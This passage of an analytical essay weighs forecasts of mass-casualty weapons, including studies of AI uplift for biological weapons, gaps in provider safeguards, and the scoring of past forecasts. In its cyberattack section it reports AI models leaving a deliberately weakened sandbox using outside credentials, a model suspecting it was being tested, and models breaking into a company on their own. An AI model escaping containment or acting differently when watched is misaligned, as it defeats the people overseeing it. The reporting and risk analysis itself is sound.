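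Selection might also hide a trend. Perhaps a society in which individuals could easily kill thousands would have collapsed or built a stifling police state, leaving few people free to debate the matter. But it is just as easy to invent a story in which selection hides the disasters that strong governments cause. Without independent evidence, neither story should change a forecast much.

### Weapons that armies rejected

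Armies want weapons they can aim, stop and use without killing their own soldiers. At Loos in September 1915, British troops released chlorine gas, and in places the wind blew it back over their own trenches. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he said they had "unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also gave up little, since it had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies.

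Lists of weapons that armies adopted therefore contain too few uncontrollable ones. A forecaster who uses such a list to judge the most harm a determined person could do will make too low a forecast. A weapon that spreads to friend and foe alike is useless to a general, but people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual might not mind its spread. The size of the bias is uncertain because armies also reject weapons that do not work, which would be useless to a terrorist too.

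When governments reject a weapon and stop making it, they also reduce the danger, because there are fewer stocks to steal and fewer specialists to recruit. A forecaster who corrects for the missing weapons should raise the estimate of *d*, the deaths that one act could cause, without assuming that *N*, the number of groups with the means, is also higher.

### Secrecy, treaties and policing

Governments can also keep dangerous events out of the public record. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the military's responsibility was not acknowledged until President Yeltsin did so in 1992. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Forecasters who relied on public information in the 1980s would have counted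 too few accidents and weapons, and so underestimated the risk. Police forces, by contrast, like to announce that they have foiled a deadly plot. Some of those plots had no chance of working, so a forecast that counts them all may be too high.

Treaties and policing prevent some attacks. Bostrom partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one. The record already reflects this protection, so it is a fair basis for a forecast as long as the protection stays equally effective. A forecaster who takes the low rate of attacks from the record and then lowers it further because the police are good counts the effect of policing twice.

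The forecast will be too low if protection weakens or does not cover a new weapon. If the police stop 90 of every 100 serious plots instead of 95, the number of successful attacks doubles from five to ten. Better policing would make the forecast too high.

Protection also limits what a record without a catastrophe can show about motives. No terrorist group has had a nuclear weapon, so there are no cases for estimating how often such a group would use one. With *n* = 0, the rule of succession gives a probability of one half, which only reflects the uniform prior. Aum Shinrikyo's use of its chemical weapons is at least some evidence that such a group would use a nuclear weapon. The absence of nuclear terrorism is good evidence that guards, treaties and the difficulty of making fissile material have worked so far, but it is hardly any evidence that a group with a nuclear weapon would choose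 not to use it.

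## Whether the record holds when software supplies the skill

The record reflects attackers' need for helpers as well as the protection of guards and treaties. Kelly explains the low death tolls of lone attackers by the many skilled helpers that a large killing requires, some of whom refuse or go to the police. A forecaster who extends the record into the future therefore assumes that attackers will still need helpers. AI might end that need. On The Technium, Kelly himself describes how cheap superhuman AI could replace the hundreds of people behind a weapon, solve the technical problems and perhaps even earn the money to pay for the work.

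The argument has four premises:

- AI supplies the expertise that a plotter would otherwise have to recruit.
- A lack of expertise is what stopped earlier plotters.
- Once AI does the helpers' work, nobody is left who might refuse or report the plot.
- Defenders do not improve fast enough to cancel the attackers' gain.

The argument can keep some force even if any one premise is only partly true. In the earlier recruitment example, a plot that needed 50 helpers got through about 8 per cent of the time. If AI did the work of 40 of them, the figure would rise to 60 per cent.

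### A randomized trial in the laboratory

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available means. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence so far, a trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. For eight weeks they worked in an equipped laboratory, without teachers or written protocols, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

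Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). Nine successes are too few for a precise comparison, so Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. Because they did this after the trial, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

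| Comparison | Success rate with AI divided by rate without it | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Core sequence, later model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| Typical single task, later model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

The trial rules out a very large benefit from AI. Its planners had assumed that about 40 per cent of the AI group, or 31 people, would finish, and four did. But the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the odds of success. That would have meant about 12 per cent of the AI group finishing, a difference that a trial of this size would miss nearly two times in three.

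Small gains might also multiply over a long project. If three independent steps each had an uplift of 1.42, the combined uplift would be about 2.9. The gains did not multiply this way here, since the model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32. But AI did help people get further. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

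Participants in the trial were given a laboratory and materials and never had to join the tasks into one project, which made their work easier than a real plot. But they worked four hours a day, could not ask anyone for help and had no strong reason to persist, which made it harder. The average result of 77 paid volunteers is also a poor guide to what the most gifted or determined person among millions could do, and that person matters most for a single-action catastrophe. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill with them are improving.

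### Knowledge on paper and skill at the bench

The same generation of models made a large difference to work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert results, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

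Together, the two studies suggest that AI supplies knowledge but that people still have to learn the hand skills. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that this is only part of the explanation. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as successful at a planning step that needed no hand skill. Only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, and the models had frequently given bad advice. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than the 21 per cent (12 of 56) implied by the original count.

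Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore show a larger uplift, but no group appears to have published one as of December 2026.

### What developers report about newer models

Developers' own tests cover the newer models, but the developers also decide what the results mean. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources.

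Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2. In between, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August had listed an updated threshold for novel weapons. As with Dupuy's scores, a forecaster who reads the cards as a series has to check that "below CB-2" meant the same thing each time.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and still placed it below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from exercises in which teams used the model on hard scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive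 failures of judgment". The blogger agrees with the decision but asks what score would have met the threshold. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell how close the model is to it.

These results are strong evidence that AI supplies some of the expertise a plotter would need. But they come mostly from people who could already judge an answer, and a tool that saves specialists three weeks may still be little use to a novice. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), a data scientist with a long background in biodefence, examines how far such tests are from estimating real-world risk.

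### Whether expertise was the bottleneck

A lack of skill was mostly not the obstacle to building nuclear weapons, because most of the work was producing the fuel. AI that replaced every scientist at Los Alamos would have removed less than 2 per cent of the Manhattan Project's workforce. Aum Shinrikyo is better evidence that skill was the obstacle, since its weapons worked badly even though it had money. But its recruits included trained scientists, so it lacked something beyond a science degree.

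In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) divide laboratory skill into levels. Routine techniques take days or weeks to learn, whereas learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that biosecurity specialists rely too much on novices' lack of routine skills, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

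That number is also evidence against the alarming conclusion. If routine skill were enough, hundreds of thousands of people would have had the means for decades, yet no small group has killed even a thousand people with a biological weapon. Either these people lacked something scarcer, such as expert judgment, or hardly any of them wanted to carry out an attack. In the first case, the danger depends on whether AI supplies judgment, and Anthropic still finds its best model weak at that. In the second, giving more people the routine skills would raise *N*, the number with the means, but *q*, the chance that any one of them acts, would stay tiny.

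Machines may eventually take over the bench work too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. Turner notes that the researchers did not show that novices could do dangerous work with it. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and repaired it. They resemble Boeing's employees more than Kelly's accomplices. Someone who misused such a laboratory would depend on many skilled workers but would not have to persuade any of them to help.

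### The provider as a new accomplice

A plotter who replaces 40 recruits with a commercial AI model still depends on the company that runs it, which can refuse requests and call the police. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind vet users who want their most advanced capabilities and monitor account activity.

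These checks have gaps. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. In July 2026, researchers at Cambridge found that Boko Haram militants had used five companies' models for weapons engineering as well as propaganda. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report. The users were contractors rather than the public, which limited the danger.

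Software also fails differently from people. A trick that defeats a filter once will probably defeat it again, whereas fifty human helpers each make up their own minds. Suppose a plot requires 100 suspicious requests and the provider has a 2 per cent chance of catching each one. If those chances were independent, only 13 per cent of plots would get through, a stronger barrier than ten human recruits. But they are far from independent, and a plotter who finds a trick that works may face no resistance at all. A refusal is also less final than a tip to the police, because the user can try another company. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers has no provider to refuse or report them.

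So the premise that no one is left who can refuse to help is false for today's best commercial models and close to true for downloaded ones. The protection that refusal provides would then last only as long as downloadable models stay well behind the best commercial ones.

### Kelly's reply about defence

Kelly expects society to use the same AI to "identify, block, and prevent" abuse. In computer security, there is good evidence that he is at least partly right. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as saying that each round of work with Anthropic's models has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company has found and fixed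 more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Defenders have had the best tools first because Anthropic restricts the strongest version to vetted users, but their lead is short. Amodei puts the gap between leading American companies at a few months and the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months.

Kelly's reply is weaker for biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be developed, made and given to people while the disease spreads. Defenders do better if they act earlier, by screening orders for genetic material and watching for suspicious users, and governments have begun to pay for this. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has imposed new rules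 on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a report in Science listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Both steps are too recent for anyone to know how well they work.

### Surveys on AI and epidemics

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

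| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of genetic orders | 0.4% |

A constant risk of 0.3 per cent a year comes to about 9 per cent over thirty years, and a risk of 1.5 per cent a year comes to about 36 per cent. The experts evidently think that safeguards could cancel most of the added risk. This supports Kelly, provided that companies and governments adopt the safeguards.

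Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the conditional estimates were sound, forecasts should then have moved towards 1.5 per cent. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate for a similar event was still 0.3 per cent, and they lowered it to 0.2 after seeing the results of the laboratory trial. The two panels differed, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that people change their forecasts less after a high test score than they predict they will. The middle half of the 77 forecasters' estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The later survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak also includes laboratory accidents, so even an accurate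 figure would overstate the risk from deliberate attackers.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models attacks by one person separately, using historical cases, expert opinion and reference classes. The full report concludes that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, while the summary on the centre's website gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The full report equates the increase with 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That would be a single-action catastrophe, though far below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths.

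The estimate assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a dangerous pathogen by ten percentage points, and that it also helps them plan an attack. In the laboratory trial, which is only roughly comparable, the top of the interval corresponds to a success rate of about 17 per cent with AI, a gain of nearly 11 points. A ten-point gain is therefore just within what mid-2025 models could have achieved on much simpler tasks. Later models could produce such a gain for dangerous pathogens, but nobody has observed one.

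### Cyberattacks as a reference class

AI has reduced the need for human effort most clearly in cyberattacks. ABC7 San Francisco's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that lone individuals can now create attacks that would not have been possible a year earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own, without a human attacker.

Anthropic tests whether its models will break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Help Net Security reports that the company deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering,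 so the fall doesn't mean that newer models are less able to attack. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which in Anthropic's view makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

None of this has led to mass death. A sceptic could cite cyberattacks as the best available test of the whole argument, because the need for helpers fell and people survived, while an alarmed forecaster could cite the same incidents as proof that the need for helpers can fall quickly. Both treat cyberattacks as a reference class for weapons that kill, but the comparison holds for only part of the formula *N* × *q* × *d*. Cyberattacks are good evidence about how fast *N* can grow and how soon people use a new tool, but poor evidence about *d*, the deaths per act. Victims can usually restore a computer from a backup, and most attackers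 want money, so deaths from cyberattacks would stay near zero however capable the attackers became.

A forecast that combines deaths and economic damage is easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A payment system failure that did $100 billion in damage would count even if nobody died. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. The median chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

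Biological weapons need separate treatment because their *d* could be enormous. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published by Homeland Security News Wire in October 2026, finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

### Which series would survive

If attackers came to need far fewer helpers, some of the historical series would remain useful and others would lose most of their value.

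| Series | Use to a forecaster if helpers were no longer needed |
|---|---|
| Explosive power by weight | Unchanged, because physics sets the limits |
| Workforce behind the atomic bomb | Still a guide to the work of making fuel, until machines can build and run the plants |
| Deaths in fires, shootings and crashes caused by one person | Still valid for those methods, because the toll depends on how many people are in one place |
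| Deaths in wars between states | Largely unchanged, because states can already recruit the helpers they need |
| Past epidemics | Still a guide to how far a disease can spread, but not to how often someone would release one |
| Deaths per participant | Little use, since the number of participants could fall without any change in the weapon |
| Tail fitted to past terrorist attacks | Usable for attacks of familiar kinds, but not for extrapolating to millions of deaths |
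| Years without a small group killing a million people | Little use, because the conditions that produced the record would have changed |

Sceptics rely most on the last row. A forecaster who thinks the change began with the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would have to restart the count there, which leaves four years with no such attack. The rule of succession would then give an 86 per cent chance of one in the next thirty years, almost all of which comes from the uniform prior.

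## How past forecasts of mass-casualty weapons fared

Many forecasts of weapons disasters have passed their deadlines. To score a forecast, we need to know exactly what event it predicted, the probability the forecaster gave it, and the deadline. Few of the famous forecasts include all three.

### Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power

According to press reports, Rutherford said in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine, but he gave no probability or deadline.

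Rutherford was discussing the experiments of his day, in which physicists fired particles at atoms and used far more energy than they got back, and he was right about that method. But his remark was badly wrong as a forecast about nuclear energy in general, because he treated the only known method as the only possible one. Szilard's chain reaction was another, though in 1933 Szilard had no good grounds for a confident forecast either.

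The Rutherford story is also a poor guide to how often experts wrongly dismiss a weapon. People remember it because the bomb worked, and hardly anyone records the dismissals that turned out to be correct.

### Forecasts of new nuclear states

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, unless efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, the number of nuclear powers might grow from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never officially confirmed having nuclear weapons.

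A forecast based on the simple base rate would have been much more accurate. In the 18 years from 1945 to 1963, four countries had tested a nuclear bomb. At that rate, another two or three would have done so by 1975, for a total of about seven.

In Kennedy's defense, his forecast was conditional. Governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty later in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, so his warning may have helped to prevent what it described. This possibility makes alarms hard to score. Kennedy would have had to give separate forecasts for a world with the treaties and a world without them, and only the first could have been checked.

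Specialists made a similar error four decades later. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), the American senator Richard Lugar asked 132 experts on weapons and national security how many countries without a working nuclear weapon would acquire one, and 85 replied.

| Period from 2005 | Median answer | Average answer | New nuclear states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
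| 10 years | 4 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 20 years | 6 | 7.5 | 1 |

The one new state is North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. It had already claimed to have nuclear weapons in February 2005, so a strict count might be zero. The five-year forecasts were good, but the longer ones were much too high. Only eight of 77 experts expected fewer than two new nuclear states within ten years, and only three of 63 expected fewer than two within twenty.

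The base rate was again closer to the outcome than the experts' forecasts. Nine countries built nuclear weapons in the sixty years to 2005, counting Israel and South Africa but not North Korea. At that rate, 1.5 more countries would build them in ten years and three more in twenty. Both figures are still too high, but the twenty-year figure is half the experts' median.

### Forecasts of nuclear and biological terrorism

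In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. No such attack occurred.

Lugar's experts estimated the risk of a broader event, an attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, by terrorists or a government. Their average estimate was 16.4 per cent for the next five years and 29.2 per cent for the next ten. The medians were lower, at 10 and 20 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Nine of the 82 put the five-year risk at 50 per cent or more. No such attack took place in either period.

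Lugar also suggested that the combined risk of some nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack might be as high as 70 per cent over ten years. This forecast arguably came true in August 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Western governments blamed the Syrian state. A forecast's score can depend heavily on how broadly the event is defined, since a chemical attack by a government is quite different from a terrorist nuclear bomb.

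In December 2008 a congressional commission chaired by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent issued the most widely reported warning. Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* quotes the commission's judgment that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners, criticized the prediction, saying it depended on a government estimate under which a single letter that killed one or several people might count as such an attack. Graham had noted a few weeks earlier that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people but cost billions of dollars.

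Several people in the United States received letters containing ricin in 2013, but none of them died. The forecast failed under any definition that requires mass casualties. It may nearly have come true if a single dangerous letter is enough, but it would not then have been a forecast of mass death.

The physicist Richard Garwin gave a much higher rate than Lugar's experts did. In testimony quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007), he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20 per cent, adding that it could be 10. The blog pointed out that 20 per cent a year compounds to nearly 90 per cent over ten years, and estimated the true annual risk at about a tenth of Garwin's figure, or 2 per cent. Garwin's forecast covered only one year, but if we extend each rate to the nineteen years that followed, the chance of no explosion is 1.4 per cent at 20 per cent a year, 14 per cent at 10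 per cent, and 68 per cent at 2 per cent. The absence of an explosion is therefore strong evidence against the 20 per cent rate, but little evidence for or against the 2 per cent rate.

### What a failed alarm shows

A forecaster who gives an event a 30 per cent chance expects it not to happen. If it doesn't, the forecaster gave 70 per cent to the actual outcome, while a sceptic who said 1 per cent gave it 99 per cent. The sceptic did better, but only by a factor of 1.41 (0.99 / 0.70). Someone who began with equal confidence in the two should now give the sceptic a 59 per cent chance of being right.

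If the events are independent, the factors from repeated failures multiply. The combined factor in the sceptic's favour is 5.7 after five failures and about 23 after nine. Nine failures would therefore make someone who started with even odds more than 95 per cent confident in the sceptic. A single success would outweigh all nine, because the alarmed forecaster considered it 30 times as likely as the sceptic did.

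The alarms of the 2000s were far from independent. Allison answered Lugar's survey and, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard, was a member of the Graham-Talent commission. More importantly, the predicted events overlap, so a terrorist nuclear attack on New York in 2010 would have fulfilled all three forecasts.

| Forecast | Probability of the event | Deadline | Probability given to what happened |
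|---|---|---|---|
| Allison: nuclear terrorist attack on America | More than 50% | 2014 | Less than 50% |
| Lugar's experts, average: nuclear attack anywhere | 29% | 2015 | 71% |
| Graham-Talent commission: terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction | More than 50% | End of 2013 | Less than 50% |

If we read "more likely than not" generously as exactly 50 per cent and treat the three forecasts as independent, the chance that all three would fail is 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.5, or 18 per cent. A sceptic who gave each event a 5 per cent chance would have put it at 86 per cent, so the three failures are 4.8 times as likely on the sceptic's view. If all three forecasts describe essentially one risk, they count as a single forecast of 50 per cent, and the factor falls to 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. The true factor lies between these two values, which is a good reason to trust such forecasts less but not to dismiss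 the risk.

Eighty-two of Lugar's experts answered the five-year question on nuclear attack, but their answers can be checked against only one outcome, so they provide only one test of accuracy. *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009), an Arms Control Wonk post by one of the respondents, looked back at the survey's "pessimistic findings" with a year of the forecast period left. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* reviewed attempts to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism and found that the estimates differ widely. Experience could hardly have brought them closer together, since the outcome has been the same every year.

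### The wager between Rees and Pinker

The astronomer Martin Rees set a much clearer threshold when he predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. In 2017 Steven Pinker took the other side of a $400 bet, with the winnings going to charity. Neither stated a probability. At even odds, the bet favoured Rees only if he thought the event more likely than not. But the stakes were small, and Rees (2021) recounts in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* that he fervently hoped to lose, so he may have accepted the bet without thinking the event that likely.

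Rees argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and that it might take only one of them. Pinker replied that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still also have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. He also argued from the base rate that the odds are against any "extreme and specific category of event" that has never happened before.

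That rule is good for one category at a time but less reassuring when there are many. If there were a hundred independent kinds of unprecedented disaster, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10 per cent in a given year and about 63 per cent over a decade. A forecaster could therefore be right that each kind is improbable but wrong to expect a decade without any.

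COVID-19 then killed well over a million people within the period. The wager excluded natural pandemics, so its outcome depends on whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait for better evidence.

According to the science writer Matt Ridley, who argues for a laboratory origin, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. A question with matching terms, which the user Tamay wrote for the forecasting website Metaculus, resolved as "No" in January 2025.

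Pinker therefore won, but he told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at about 60 per cent, and Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, agreed that winning did not settle the scientific question. Ridley's complaint about the terms is fair, because most of the agencies had never taken a position on the origin. The criterion tested whether they would take a position more than it tested Rees's prediction.

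The evidence on the origin of COVID-19 remains incomplete. A World Health Organization expert group found that the weight of available evidence suggests the virus spread from animals (WHO, 2025). The organization's director-general said that all hypotheses must still be considered, and China has not shared much of the information the group needs. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's original members repeat that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. The CIA leans towards a laboratory origin, but with low confidence, according to a summary from Rutgers University.

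This uncertainty makes the forecast impossible to score fairly. Someone who gave Rees's event a 2 per cent chance made an excellent forecast if the origin was natural, but missed one of the deadliest events in a century if it was a leak. A natural origin would leave the base rate of such disasters at zero. An accidental leak would show that a single research project can kill millions, and so raise estimates of *d*, the deaths per act. It would not be evidence about *q*, the chance that someone with the means chooses to kill, because nobody would have intended the deaths.

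### Tetlock's study of 25-year forecasts

A fairer test would include many forecasts, both of events that happened and of events that did not. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected a small set of such forecasts in 1988 and 1997. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

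Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates would officially declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The candidates included Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, and one entry covered any terrorist group or other non-state actor. In 1997 the participants also forecast changes to national borders through secession or disputes between states. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions on which change was uncommon but plausible, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

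The forecasts were scored using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The results cover 25 years.

| Method | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Predict no change in every case | 0.12 | 0.23 |
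| Give every case the actual base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts on the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Tetlock and colleagues calculated the base rate in the second row after the fact, which gave it an unfair advantage. It was 12 per cent for nuclear status and 23 per cent for borders. Even so, experts on proliferation clearly beat it over 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the changes that occurred and 9 per cent to those that did not. Non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. Experts on borders also beat the base rate but did no better than non-experts, and both groups expected too few changes.

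The proliferation experts did well because they knew which countries to watch. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. A base rate can predict how many countries will get the bomb, but predicting which ones requires knowledge of particular countries.

The evidence is thinner than the scores suggest. All the successes in nuclear forecasting concern India, Pakistan and North Korea. Only four proliferation experts took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The main statistical test treats forecasts about the same country over 5, 10 and 25 years as separate cases, which probably makes the experts' advantage look more certain than it is. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they posed "easy questions in a placid period of history".

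The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat. Proliferation experts put it at 5 per cent within ten years and 40 per cent within a hundred, while the other participants put it at 13 and 42 per cent. The experts' two figures are consistent, because a constant risk of 5 per cent per decade compounds to 40 per cent over a century, whereas a risk of 13 per cent per decade would compound to 75 per cent. The experts have scored better so far, but they would have scored worse if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022.

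### How to score forecasts of rare events

The Brier score is poorly suited to catastrophes because it barely distinguishes between very low probabilities. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1 per cent chance, another gives it 0.01 per cent, and it happens, they score 0.98 and nearly 1.00, although the first thought it a hundred times as likely. For such events, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The first forecaster would score 4.6, the second 9.2, and one who had said zero would score infinity.

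The logarithmic score penalizes forecasters for recklessly dismissing a disaster, but only after the disaster happens. If nothing happens, the two forecasters score 0.01 and 0.0001, and it would take a great many such forecasts to tell who was better. Forecasters can build a record faster on related events that happen more often, such as outbreaks or thefts of nuclear material. That record is useful only if skill at forecasting small events carries over to large ones, which nobody has shown for catastrophes.

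Percentages of correct forecasts can be even more misleading. Kott and colleagues cite a 2018 assessment by Kott and Perconti to support their claim that long-range forecasts of military technology can be about 70 to 80 per cent accurate. The assessment covered forecasts that looked 20 to 30 years ahead, which is long enough to matter for planning. But the figure depends on how graders treat vague or partly fulfilled predictions, and on how many of the predictions were easy to get right.

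In Tetlock's data, a forecaster who predicted no change in nuclear status for every candidate would have been right on 37 of 42 questions over 25 years, or 88 per cent, but would have missed every new nuclear power. Kott and Perconti's 70 to 80 per cent accuracy may reflect more skill than that, since technology forecasts usually predict change. But even a correct prediction that armies would have a certain weapon in 2020 is no guide to whether a small group would get it or how many people it would kill.

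Base rates have worked best for forecasting slow changes with several past cases, such as the number of nuclear states, where they were more accurate than both a president and a panel of specialists. They were worse at identifying which states would change status, and they gave no warning of the first atomic bomb because there were no past cases.
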